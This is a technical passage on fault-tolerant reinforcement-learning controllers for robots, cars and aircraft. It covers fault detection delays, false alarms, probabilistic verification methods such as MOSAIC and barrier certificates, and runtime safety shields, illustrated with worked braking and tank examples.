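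Learning a new policy after the fault would take far too long here. Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*, let simulated robots keep learning after a fault, and the robots needed minutes to recover. This could suit a robot that can stop safely in the meantime, or one that wears slowly. Ahmed, Quiones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020), in *Fault-Tolerant Control of Degrading Systems with On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, keep retraining a controller for an aircraft's fuel valves as the system degrades, without diagnosing faults.

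Legged robots have less time than the drone. A body falling freely from 30 centimetres hits the ground in a quarter of a second. The estimator in *FT-WBC* finds the faulty joint within about 0.05 seconds, by which time the body has fallen just over a centimetre.

A longer history reduces noise but includes more outdated evidence. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez tested this by breaking four thrusters a quarter of the way through an episode instead of at the start. The success rate of a policy that used the last 32 observations dropped from 64% to 49%. Their main policy, which has a compact memory, dropped from 70% to 65%. Even a policy that received the true fault immediately dropped from 82% to 76%, so problems with detection don't explain all of the loss.

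Detection times can also vary within one system. In a simulation in *Information-Driven Fault Detection and Identification for Multi-Agent Spacecraft Systems* (2025), the same method detected an actuator fault immediately in one spacecraft and a few time steps later in another. In another run, with an attack on the sensors, one of the two detections took 180 seconds. A budget based on the average detection time would be too short for cases like this.

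In the cruise-control example, acting early enlarges the budget. Suppose the car's brake has lost half its force, and a spare brake restores full braking as soon as the controller switches it on. If the controller brakes at half force for t seconds while it diagnoses the fault, the car closes an extra 4t − 0.125t² metres. The policy that brakes at once has 18 metres to spare, compared with 2 metres for the policy that waits two seconds.

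| Policy | Time for the diagnosis | Braking commands observed | Chance of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at once | 5.4 seconds | 54 | about 1 in 8,000 |
| Waits two seconds | 0.5 seconds | 5 | 13% |

The last column uses the earlier measurement error of 0.5 and the threshold of 0.75. The late policy has the same estimator and the same spare brake, but it has to decide from much weaker evidence. A car that adapts therefore still needs a margin, but only enough to stay safe until it has diagnosed the fault, rather than enough to survive the fault without adapting.

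### False alarms and missed faults

An estimator can report a fault in a healthy actuator, which is a false alarm, or fail to report a real one. Moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. If the car's controller reports a fault only when the estimate is below 0.6, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more half-strength brakes. Reducing both errors requires better sensors or more time.

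Even a tiny error rate matters when a controller runs continuously. A robot that checks twelve joints fifty times a second makes 2.16 million checks an hour. At one false alarm per million checks, it has about two false alarms an hour. If a real fault occurs once in a thousand hours, there are more than two thousand false alarms for each real one. The designer can require an alarm to persist for several steps, but this delays the detection of real faults. It also prevents fewer false alarms than it would if the estimates were independent, because successive estimates share most of their history and tend to repeat the same error.

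Training can make false alarms more likely if faults are more common in the training data than on real robots. A network trained on squared error learns to output the average label of training examples that resemble its input, so its output reflects how common faults were in training. Suppose some stretch of motion is ten times as likely with a faulty joint as with a healthy one. If half of the training episodes contained the fault, the network should learn to output about 91% for that motion. If only one real robot in a thousand has the fault, the correct probability is about 1%. An engineer can correct the output for this difference, but only with an estimate of the real fault rate.

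Most published results come from robots with a fault, so they provide little evidence about false alarms. Performance on a healthy robot provides some indirectly. For the arm studied by Khoshnazar and colleagues, the loss of 0.6 points suggests that wrong corrections did little damage, even though 90% of the training runs involved a fault. The small limit on each correction probably also helped.

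### Faults in idle actuators

An actuator that isn't being used gives no evidence about its condition. In the formula for k̂, a command of zero adds nothing to Σ u_i², so the typical error doesn't shrink while the command stays at zero. A brake that fails on an open road can go undetected for an hour. A rudder that jams in its central position has no visible effect while the aircraft flies straight, because a healthy rudder would be in the same place.

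For such a fault, the time budget starts when the controller first needs the actuator, which may be the worst time to discover it. The late cruise policy, for example, gets no information about its brake until it has 34 metres left and needs 32 of them.

A controller can test the actuator in advance, but a gentle test provides weak evidence. Braking at a fifth of full force makes the typical error five times as large, so the controller needs 25 times as many commands for the same accuracy. That means 400 gentle commands instead of the sixteen full ones, or 40 seconds of light braking. An open road may leave plenty of time for this, but the braking slows the car by 8 metres per second unless the engine compensates. A gentle test can also miss a fault that appears only under full load.

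*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) describes a controller that plans its movements partly to make faults easier to identify. It deals with a spacecraft's camera, but the principle also applies to actuators. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez suggest deliberate test movements for thrusters that are stuck open, which they think may be impossible to identify from ordinary motion. A stuck thruster pushes the robot, so the difficulty is presumably working out where the push comes from. Their results don't suggest that identifying stuck thrusters is the main problem, because knowing the true fault raised success by 12 points with stuck thrusters and by 28 with dead ones.

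### Cautious until the diagnosis is settled

A controller can keep a large margin while it is uncertain about its actuators and return to normal operation once the evidence is clear. For example, a car that has just left the workshop would stay farther behind the car ahead until it had braked a few times. If this applies to one trip in ten, the performance lost to caution falls to a tenth of what it would be if the car were cautious on every trip.

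The combination also shortens the first part of the time budget, because noticing that something is wrong usually takes less evidence than finding out what it is. The controller can slow down or back away after the first surprising response and use the time it gains to identify the fault.

*GRAM* (2024) tests a combination of this kind for walking robots. A network estimates the robot's present conditions from recent observations and measures how uncertain the estimate is. The policy adapts to the estimated conditions when the uncertainty is low, and shifts towards a robust behaviour that it learned against an adversary when the uncertainty is high. The paper reports that one policy can do both. The uncertainty concerns the robot's dynamics in general, which can change because of a heavy load as well as a weak motor, so the result doesn't establish how well the combination works for actuator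 faults.

None of the studies of actuator faults described above compares such a policy with both one that is always cautious and one that is never cautious. The closest is *FT-WBC*, but its robot changes in the opposite direction, moving normally until the estimator reports a fault and then leaning less. At the tallest table, with a locked joint, this kept the robot upright in 14 of 20 trials, but it placed the object in only 9.

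The combination has a gap that better estimators can't close. The controller may correctly conclude that the brake is healthy and drive with a small margin, but the brake can still fail a minute later. The margin at that moment has to cover the whole time budget for the new fault, including the first steps, when nothing looks wrong yet. A controller that is certain the brake works now can drop the extra caution it kept while it was unsure, but it still needs the margin for a future fault.

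## Verifying a trained controller under a fault model

Engineers have to check that a controller's margin is large enough. The obvious way is to run the controller in a simulator with faults and count the collisions. If the cruise controller runs 10,000 times from random gaps and speeds without a collision, the average chance of a collision is below 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

An average over test runs can miss a small region of starting states from which the controller always collides. Gaps and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many starting states, and the engineer has tried only 10,000. If the region makes up a hundred-thousandth of the starting states, the tests will miss it about nine times out of ten, but a car whose usual route leads through it will still collide. Such regions are a realistic worry with neural networks, because a tiny change in a network's input can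 sometimes change its output completely.

A large advantage of sampling is that it works on complicated systems. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) apply it to a small racing car that steers by laser scanner and to an underwater vehicle. They record how close each run comes to breaking a safety limit, then compute a high-confidence upper bound on a risk measure such as CVaR. The bound applies to runs whose starting states come from the same distribution as the test runs, but it doesn't cover every starting state.

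A proof can cover every state in a region if the engineer has an exact model of the system and its faults, and enough computing power. The computing requirement is very restrictive.

### From a controller to a random process

Bacci and Parker's 2020 paper introduces MOSAIC, an algorithm that computes an upper bound on the probability that a trained policy reaches an unsafe state within k steps. MOSAIC combines the policy π, the environment function E and the fault function f into one random process, as described earlier.

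Let P(s, s′) be the resulting probability of moving from s to s′, and p_k(s) the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from s. Then:

- p_k(s) = 1 if s is unsafe
- p_0(s) = 0 if s is safe
- p_k(s) = Σ P(s, s′)·p_{k−1}(s′) if s is safe and k is at least 1

In one example, a tank's level rises by 4 percentage points per step while its drain is closed and falls by 4 while it is open. The policy commands the drain to open whenever the level is 90% or higher. Each command fails with probability 0.1, which leaves the drain closed for that step. The tank overflows above 100%.

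If the tank starts at 95%, the first command succeeds with probability 0.9 and the level falls to 91%, from which the tank can't overflow in one more step. The command fails with probability 0.1, and the level rises to 99%. A second failure then raises it to 103%, so p_2(95) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

This calculation is easy for a single starting state, even over longer periods. With two possible outcomes per command, seven steps allow at most 2⁷ = 128 histories, and a computer can add up the probabilities of the bad ones. But the engineer wants an answer for every starting level between, say, 82% and 98%, which is harder to compute.

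### Boxes in place of states

MOSAIC groups states into boxes. A box gives a range for each variable, for example a gap of 49 to 50 metres and a speed of 35 to 36 metres per second. MOSAIC applies E to the whole box with interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. The resulting box may be larger than necessary, but it contains every state that could follow.

This works only if the policy gives the same command everywhere in the box, because different commands lead to different places. Bacci and Parker therefore split each box until the network's choice is the same throughout every piece. They add a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network chooses a particular action and positive where it doesn't. Then they use a method called branch and bound, which repeats three steps:

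1. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the new layer's output over the box.
2. If both bounds are negative, the network always chooses the action there. If both are positive, it never does.
3. If zero lies between the bounds, cut the box in half across its longest side and go back to the first step with each half.

A network with a single hidden unit is enough for the tank. Its output is h(x) = 5 − ReLU(x − 85), where x is the level in percent and ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The policy opens the drain if h(x) is zero or less, which happens from 90% upwards. For levels from 82 to 98, x − 85 lies between −3 and 13, so the ReLU term lies between 0 and 13 and h lies between −8 and 5. Because these bounds include both positive and negative values, they don't determine whether the policy opens the drain. Splitting the range at its midpoint, 90, determines the action in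 each half, since h is positive below 90 and zero or negative from 90 upwards.

The bounds are looser in a network with three layers of 64 units, because each unit's range is computed from ranges that are already too wide. MOSAIC limits this error by bounding each unit's output with straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between l and u, with zero in between, its output y must satisfy y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). For l = −3 and u = 13, the last condition allows y to be as high as 2.4 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. This overestimate can't make the conclusion wrong, but MOSAIC may have to cut the box into more pieces.

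### Two steps by hand

The boxes become the states of a Markov decision process. Because the controller's policy is fixed, the "decision" is the choice of which piece of the box the true state lies in.

Suppose the tank starts somewhere between 82% and 98%. This box has two pieces:

- **82 to 90 (drain closed):** the level rises to between 86 and 94. One more step can take it to 98 at most, so the probability of an overflow is 0.
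- **90 to 98 (drain opens):** with probability 0.9 the level falls to between 86 and 94, which is again safe for one more step. With probability 0.1 it rises to between 94 and 102. Part of this box is above 100, so MOSAIC counts the whole box as unsafe.

The second piece therefore has a value of 0.1, which is also the maximum over both pieces. This is the correct worst case, because a tank at 97% overflows after one failed command. But it is ten times too high for a tank at 95%, and a tank at 85% is in no danger.

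MOSAIC refines the result by halving each starting box whose bound is still too high and repeating the calculation for each half. The table gives the bound for different starting levels after each round.

| Starting level | True probability | No refinement | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 to 90 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 to 92 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
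| 92 to 94 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 94 to 96 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 96 to 98 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After three rounds the bounds are exact, because the important levels (92 and 96) happen to fall on the cuts. If they didn't, some box would always contain both safer and more dangerous levels, and its bound would stay too high however small the box became.

### Why the maximum is an upper bound

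The paper's main theorem is that, for every real state in a box, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps is at most the MDP's maximum for that box. The proof is by induction on k.

For k = 0, only the present state matters. A box counts as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state, so a box that counts as safe contains none.

Now suppose that the claim holds for k − 1 steps, and take any safe state s. If its box counts as unsafe, the bound is 1, so the claim holds. Otherwise, one piece of the box contains s. The policy gives the same command throughout that piece, so f gives the same outcomes with the same probabilities as at s. Each real state that can follow lies inside the corresponding next box, whose value is at least the state's probability. The value of the piece is therefore at least p_k(s), and the MDP's maximum is at least as high.

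MOSAIC's approximations can only overestimate the probability of failure. A bound of 0.001 therefore shows that failure is unlikely, but a bound of 0.3 can mean either that the controller is dangerous or that the boxes are too coarse. Bacci and Parker suggest adding lower bounds in future work to help distinguish these cases.

### Seven steps of balancing

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two balancing tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of benchmark environments. In the pendulum task, the controller turns a pole left or right about one end. In cart-pole, it pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. Every command was sticky, meaning it had a 0.2 probability of executing twice.

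The policies were deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action with a neural network and take the action with the highest estimate. Each had three layers of 64 units and was trained for 6,000 episodes, with the faults present throughout.

| | Pendulum | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the state | 2 | 4 |
| Horizon | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| Boxes in the MDP | about 160,000 | about 75,000 |
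| Boxes after 50 rounds of refinement | about 225,000 | not reported |
| Computing time | roughly 50 minutes | roughly 30 minutes |

For the pendulum, one side of the map of starting states has a bound of exactly zero, so no combination of sticky commands can cause a loss of control from there within seven steps. According to Bacci's thesis, the dividing line slopes because the policy favours pushing left and tends to hold the pole tilted slightly to the right. For cart-pole, most starting states have a bound close to zero, but a few reach 0.33.

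A seven-step horizon is very short. Elsewhere in the thesis, Bacci gives cart-pole a step of 0.02 seconds, so the horizon is 0.14 seconds, or 0.28 seconds of motion if every command sticks. The standard Gym pendulum has a step of 0.05 seconds, which would make the horizon 0.35 seconds.

According to the thesis, verification runs longer than seven steps timed out. Every command has two possible outcomes, and each resulting box may need further splitting. If the pendulum's box count grew from 1 to 160,000 in seven steps, it multiplied by about 5.5 at each step, and ten steps would need about 27 million boxes. Grouping states still helps, because listing every state to three decimal places took too much computation after six steps.

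The benchmarks' definition of an unsafe state makes the short horizon less of a problem. An episode ends when the pole passes an angle from which the controller can no longer bring it upright. The bound therefore covers losing the ability to recover, which happens before the pole falls.

The experiment does not show that training with faults makes a policy act earlier or more cautiously, because all the policies were trained with faults. Neither the paper nor the thesis chapter on MOSAIC compares them with policies trained without faults.

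Sticky actions are also an odd fault for testing early action. If the policy would have repeated its command, a sticky command only moves the system further along its current path. For the cruise car, a braking command that executes twice slows the car more, and braking earlier doesn't help against that. Stickiness does harm when the policy was about to change its command, as a balancing controller often is. This gives the policy a reason to stay away from the edge of the safe region, but little reason to start a manoeuvre sooner.

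### Tighter shapes and randomised policies

Boxes include impossible states when variables depend on each other. Suppose the gap to the car in front is 49 to 50 metres and is closing at 7 to 8 metres per second. One second later the gap is between 41 and 43 metres, so the next box includes a gap of 43 metres with a closing speed of 8 metres per second. That state is impossible, because a gap closing at that speed would be at most 42 metres by then. The box covers twice the area of the possible states, and after another second it covers three times the area.

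In 2022, Bacci and Parker replaced boxes with template polyhedra, shapes whose sides face a fixed set of directions. The simplest one beyond the rectangle is the octagon, which also limits the sum and the difference of two variables. In the example, the new gap plus one second of closing speed must equal the old gap, which lies between 49 and 50. Adding this limit on the sum removes exactly the impossible corners.

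The 2022 paper uses the interval MDPs described earlier to verify policies that choose their actions at random. Each shape has a range of probabilities for every action. Bacci and Parker find the ranges with mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method that can encode a ReLU network. They split a shape if any of its ranges is wider than a set limit. The verifier then assumes the worst piece and the worst probabilities within each range.

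For example, suppose a policy brakes with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 across some shape, and not braking leads to an unsafe state. The upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state is then 0.3. The paper's models have no faults, but if one brake command in ten also failed, the car would brake with a probability of at least 0.63, and the bound would rise to 0.37.

The results for adaptive cruise control over seven steps depend strongly on the settings. In the table, "merging" means replacing a shape that lies entirely inside an earlier one with that earlier shape, which saves time but loses accuracy.

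| Shape | Widest range allowed | Merging | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | Yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |

The bound falls by a factor of twenty even though the controller has not improved. An engineer who saw only the first row would probably reject the controller.

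Even with better shapes, the method typically reached horizons, within three hours, of only 7 steps for cruise control, 6 for a pendulum and 20 for a simple bouncing ball.

### Reaching further ahead

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) extends its analysis to 40 one-second steps. The networks issue advisories for an aircraft to climb or descend when another approaches. The unsafe state is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

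MOSAIC builds new boxes as it moves forward in time, whereas Katz and colleagues divide the whole state space into cells and reuse them. They start by giving every cell that touches the unsafe region a probability of 1 and all the others 0, then repeat the recursion until the probabilities stop changing. If the network could give more than one piece of advice within a cell, they assume it gives the worst one. If the next states overlap several cells, they assign all the probability to the most dangerous one.

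That second assumption can make the bound very loose, and tightening it takes a lot of computation. In a simplified version of the problem, with the other aircraft descending at a fixed speed, the bound at 40 seconds was at first 1, which holds for any controller. Splitting the cells whose possible successors differed most lowered it to 0.0305 but raised the number of cells from 340,000 to 8.9 million. For the full problem, the method took about ten days on nine processor cores and gave a bound of 0.0605. It also revealed an error in how the policy had been generated, which Katz and colleagues think people could easily have overlooked.

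Katz and colleagues model something close to actuator faults. The aircraft follows each piece of advice one step (one second) late, and 20% of the time it accelerates in the opposite direction. They had slow or mistaken pilots in mind, but a faulty actuator could have the same effect. They draw the errors independently each second, so the guarantee doesn't cover a pilot who misunderstands the advice and keeps flying the wrong way.

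The problem is much simpler when the states and actions are finite. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) start at the initial state, query the network for its action probabilities, add every state that can follow, and repeat this for each new state until no more appear. The result is a Markov chain, which standard software can solve with no limit on the time horizon. The network can be any size because the method only queries it. If a controller used continuous measurements, they would first have to be rounded, and the result would hold only for the rounded model.

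One of their results shows the risk of leaving rare events out of a model. In a game about climbing a wall under falling objects, the collision probability was 0 when they checked only the policy's most probable actions and 1 when they included all its actions. Over unlimited time, a small chance of collision at each step can make a collision certain, whether that chance comes from a randomised policy or a faulty motor. Another benchmark has a "slickness" setting, the probability that the agent stays where it is, which has the same effect as a dropped command. They don't study how this setting changes the result.

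This is also why a guarantee for unlimited time is harder to get with faults than without. In a chapter on controllers with working actuators, Bacci proves safety for unlimited time by computing shapes that cover the reachable states until each new shape lies inside those already found. The method succeeded for 20 of 22 cruise controllers, and for 3 of 6 cart-pole controllers with a step of 0.02 seconds. When he added a small error to the cruise controllers' measurements, it succeeded for only 5 of the 22. With random faults, the tank will eventually overflow with probability 1, so we can only ask how likely an overflow is in a given period.

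### Certificates

A certificate can cover a long period without following every history. It is a function B that assigns each state a number for how dangerous it is. B must be at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its average value must rise by at most c in one step from any safe state. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from state s is then at most B(s) + ck. This follows from the recursion for p_k, because each step adds at most c to the bound.

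For the tank, suppose the level starts at 86% and moves in steps of 4 points. One possible certificate is:

| Level | 86 | 90 | 94 | 98 | 102 (overflow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 1/729 | 1/81 | 1/9 | 1 |

At 98%, the average value of B after one step is 0.9 × 1/81 + 0.1 × 1 = 1/9, so B doesn't rise on average. The same is true at 94% and 90%. B rises only from 86%, where the drain is closed and the level is certain to reach 90%, so c = 1/729. The probability of an overflow within 100 steps is therefore at most 100/729, or about 14%. The true probability is about 5%. The bound is loose, but it took only four short calculations, whereas following every history for 100 steps is infeasible.

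For a complicated system, nobody can write B down by hand, so researchers train a second neural network to represent it. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that this shifts the verification work to B. Someone still has to prove that the condition on B holds in every state, which again means analysing a network over infinitely many inputs.

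Most of the tools that Marzari and colleagues compare are step-wise, meaning they check one decision at a time. Such a tool can prove that the network never commands "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even with some sensor error. It can't show what happens under an actuator fault, which occurs after the network has given the correct command. Only three methods in their comparison table cover more than one step.

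MOSAIC's approach doesn't work for continuous commands, because there is no short list of actions by which to divide a box. Some multi-step methods instead compute a range for the network's output and pass the whole range to the model of the system. They can easily account for loss of effectiveness by widening that range. If the network commands a torque between 0.4 and 0.6 and the motor delivers between half and all of it, the delivered torque lies between 0.2 and 0.6. But a method that tracks only what is possible gives a yes-or-no answer. If any command may fail, the method must allow for all of them failing, and it will call nearly every controller unsafe.

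Two other limits affect most of the controllers described so far. First, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable is divided into ten ranges, a pendulum has 100 boxes, cart-pole has 10,000, and a robot with twelve joints, each with an angle and a speed, has 10²⁴. Second, both MOSAIC and the method of Gross and Spieker require a policy without memory. A controller that detects faults from its last five observations meets this requirement only if the engineer adds those observations to the state, which then has several times as many variables.

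### The missing comparison

To test whether training with faults makes a policy act earlier, an experiment would need two groups of policies, one trained with perfect actuators and the other with faults. Both groups would use the same network, algorithm, reward and amount of training. Each should contain at least a dozen policies, since Bacci's cart-pole results suggest that similar controllers can differ in whether anyone can prove them safe. The fault should be a dropped command, with time passing as usual, because sticky actions give little reason to act early.

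The engineer would then verify both groups under the same fault model, with the same shapes and settings. Otherwise the results could differ for reasons unrelated to the controller, as they did with 0.62 and 0.031. The engineer would also sample runs from the same states to estimate the true probability and compare it with each upper bound.

Comparing two policies by their worst cases can hide a difference in safety that only a region-by-region comparison would show. Suppose a second tank policy waits until the level reaches 95% before it opens the drain. For starting levels between 92% and 95%, its probability of an overflow within two steps is 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the policy that opens at 90%. At all other levels from 82% to 98%, the two policies are equally safe. The worst case over the whole range is 0.1 for both, because neither can prevent an overflow if the drain command fails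 at 97%.

A lower probability wouldn't show what the policy had learned, so the engineer should also run both groups without faults and record the gap at which each policy first brakes and the gap it keeps afterwards. If the policies trained with faults brake earlier but then keep the same gap as the others, they have become more timely without becoming more conservative. If they keep a larger gap throughout, they have become more conservative, and the engineer can measure how much performance they lose.

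The main practical obstacle is the short horizon. The check covers seven steps, or 0.7 seconds, but the cruise car needs eight seconds of braking. From a gap of 50 metres, neither the early policy nor the late one can collide within seven steps, so both get a collision probability of zero. The engineer can get around this by using the benchmarks' definition, which treats a state as unsafe once even perfect brakes could no longer prevent a collision. The check should then begin at the point where each policy starts to brake. With one command in ten failing, the late policy loses its 2-metre margin if at least three of its first seven commands fail, which has a probability of about 2.6%. The early policy can't lose its 18-metre margin in seven steps.

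## Overriding the controller while it runs

Much of the work of verifying a learned controller is analysing its neural network. An engineer can skip this step by adding a shield to the existing policy, which checks each command before it reaches the actuators and replaces dangerous ones. The shield needs a model of the physical system and a definition of the unsafe states, but no information about how the policy chose the command.

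*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) points out that overriding the controller works even for a policy that has finished training. It also works for controllers that are not neural networks. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a filter for spacecraft that accepts commands from a human operator, a conventional controller or an AI. With an override in place, the designer can focus the reward on performance without having to express safety as a penalty.

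### Finding the states where safety is still possible

To compute a shield, Alshiekh and colleagues treat safety as a game between the controller and its environment:

1. Start with all states that are not unsafe.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead to an unsafe state or to one already removed.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to remove.

From each remaining state, the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does, as long as the model allows for it. The shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is one of these remaining states.

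One example is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. The inflow valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and has to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield blocks opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level has to stay below 100. It acts early because its model includes the valve's minimum opening time.

The car in the braking example needs three effective braking steps to stop. If the model assumes perfect brakes, the first round removes the states with one step left and at least two effective steps needed. The second removes the state with two steps left and three needed. The shield therefore lets the car coast until it has three steps left, then forces it to brake. If each braking command actually fails with probability 0.2, the car crashes 49% of the time, even though the shield works as designed.

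If the model instead allows any command to fail, solving the game removes every state in which the car still has to brake, so the shield has no safe action to offer. The designer has to limit the number of failures, as in worst-case training, or assign them probabilities.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the effect of including a fault in the shield's model. An agent crosses a slippery grid next to lava, and the model includes the slipping. The shield keeps the agent a minimum distance from the lava, and that distance depends on the chosen risk threshold (0.01 or 0.001).

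A policy that trains behind a shield may learn to rely on it. When the shield replaces a command, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either penalising the policy or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the policy has no reason to stop choosing unsafe commands. For example, if the reward favours speed, a policy driving a car will leave the braking to the shield, and the shield's model alone will determine the safety margin.

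### Allowing some risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replace the yes-or-no test with a probability. For each action a, they compute val(a), the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the controller takes a now and the safest actions afterwards. The shield allows a if

δ · val(a) ≤ the lowest val of any action in that state

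where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, with δ = 0.5 it allows up to twice the lowest risk, and with δ = 0 it allows everything.

The table gives the risks for the braking car, which still needs three effective steps.

| Steps left | Risk if it brakes now | Risk if it coasts one step | First risk divided by second | Increase in risk from coasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
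| 3 | 0.488 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.512 |
| 4 | 0.181 | 0.488 | 0.37 | 0.307 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.181 | 0.32 | 0.123 |
| 6 | 0.017 | 0.058 | 0.29 | 0.041 |

With δ = 0.5, the shield blocks coasting in every row. With δ = 0.3, it allows coasting with five steps left, because 0.3 × 0.181 = 0.054 is below 0.058. But it blocks coasting with six steps left, even though the car is safer then, because 0.3 × 0.058 = 0.0174 is just above 0.017.

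No value of δ makes this car coast with six steps left and brake with five. The ratio falls as distance increases, so a shield that blocks coasting at one distance also blocks it at every greater distance. Jansen and colleagues look only ten steps ahead in their experiments, and that limit would delay braking until the obstacle was within ten steps.

The rule works better when some risk is unavoidable. If 1% of brakes are dead from the start, the risks with seven steps left are 1.5% for braking and 2.7% for coasting, a ratio of 0.55. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows coasting with seven steps left and blocks it when six or fewer remain.

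A fixed risk limit can instead leave the controller with no allowed action. If the shield allows only actions with a risk of at most 0.05, the car has to brake with six steps left. If that command fails, the car has five steps left and even braking has a risk of 0.058, so the shield blocks every action. Jansen and colleagues mention this danger, and their rule avoids it by always allowing the safest action. A designer who prefers a fixed limit can add an exception that allows the safest action when no action meets the limit.

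The introduction to their paper describes a limit on the increase in risk, which would be a difference rather than a ratio. This version suits the braking car well. With a limit of 0.05, the shield allows coasting with six steps left and blocks it with five, and starting to brake with five steps left also gives the lowest expected penalty. But a policy could accept a small increase at every step, and these would add up over a long run.

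*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) limits the risk of an accident over the whole run. Its shield keeps a violation budget, which is the probability of an accident that it may still allow. At each step, the shield assigns a budget to every possible next state. Each state's budget must be at least the risk that remains there under the safest actions, and the average of these budgets, weighted by how likely each state is, must not exceed the current budget.

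Suppose the car has five steps left and a budget of 0.1. If it brakes and the command works, the next state needs a budget of 0.027. If the command fails, the next state needs 0.181. The average is 0.8 × 0.027 + 0.2 × 0.181 = 0.058, so the shield allows braking. Coasting always leads to the state that needs 0.181, so the shield blocks it. After a failed command the car has a budget of at least 0.181, so it can still brake. The limit on the run remains 0.1, but failed commands no longer leave the car without a permitted action.

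This shield also works when the designer knows only a range for the fault probability. If the brake fails between 10% and 30% of the time, the shield uses 30%. At that rate, braking with five steps left has a risk of 0.163, so the shield makes the car start braking with six left, where the risk is 0.070. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows exactly the policies that meet the limit under the worst probabilities in the range.

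### What the first probabilistic shield achieved

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the player collects dots while ghosts chase it. They modelled the ghosts' movements as random, with probabilities learned from small mazes. The table compares 300 episodes of training with and without the shield.

| Maze | Ghosts | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
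|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, the shield's ten-step lookahead was too short to keep the player from being surrounded. The shield doesn't account for danger beyond its horizon, which is the same weakness that causes late braking. In a simulated warehouse with forklifts, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

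These results are evidence that a shield can prevent accidents during learning, when an ordinary learner makes many mistakes. They don't show how well a shield works when actuators fail, because the player's own moves always succeeded. The shield for the largest maze took about six hours to compute.

*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that avoids most of this preparation by computing the risks during operation. While the agent carries out one task, the program analyses the choices the agent will face next. If an actuator is deteriorating, such a program could use the latest estimate of the fault probability instead of one made before deployment.

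### When a fault makes the model wrong

A fault that the model leaves out can take the system into a state the shield doesn't cover. Alshiekh and colleagues' game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, since the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. The shield's guarantee therefore no longer holds once an unmodelled fault occurs.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer describe a method called justified speculative control. It begins with a computer-checked proof that a set of actions is safe in a model of the system's physics. During operation, a monitor compares the observed movement with the model's equations after each step. The policy may choose only among the verified actions when the two agree, but may choose any action when they disagree.

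Fulton and Platzer prove that the controller stays safe as long as the model is accurate. They tested trained policies in a simulated cruise-control task from 12,848 starting states. After 100,000 training steps, their policy never crashed, while one trained by ordinary Q-learning crashed from 10,492 states. However, their policy was very poor at following the car in front, losing it from 12,375 states, compared with 2,284 for Q-learning. Fulton and Platzer write that their method fell behind less often, but their table shows the opposite.

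They then made the model wrong by shifting the cars' relative position by two units with a probability of 5%. Their policies crashed in three to seven of the starting states, depending on the amount of training, while the Q-learning policies crashed in more than 10,500. They attribute their policies' crashes to "actuator faults", but the brake still worked after each shift, so the experiment doesn't test a brake that stays weak or dead. When they raised the probability to 50%, crashes rose to 41, or 34 with a version that rewards the controller for returning to states where the model fits.

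Lifting the restriction after a fault makes some sense, because the proof that the verified actions are safe no longer holds, and the best remaining option, such as steering onto the shoulder, may not be among them. But lifting it also lets the policy accelerate towards the obstacle, in a situation that may never have appeared in its training.

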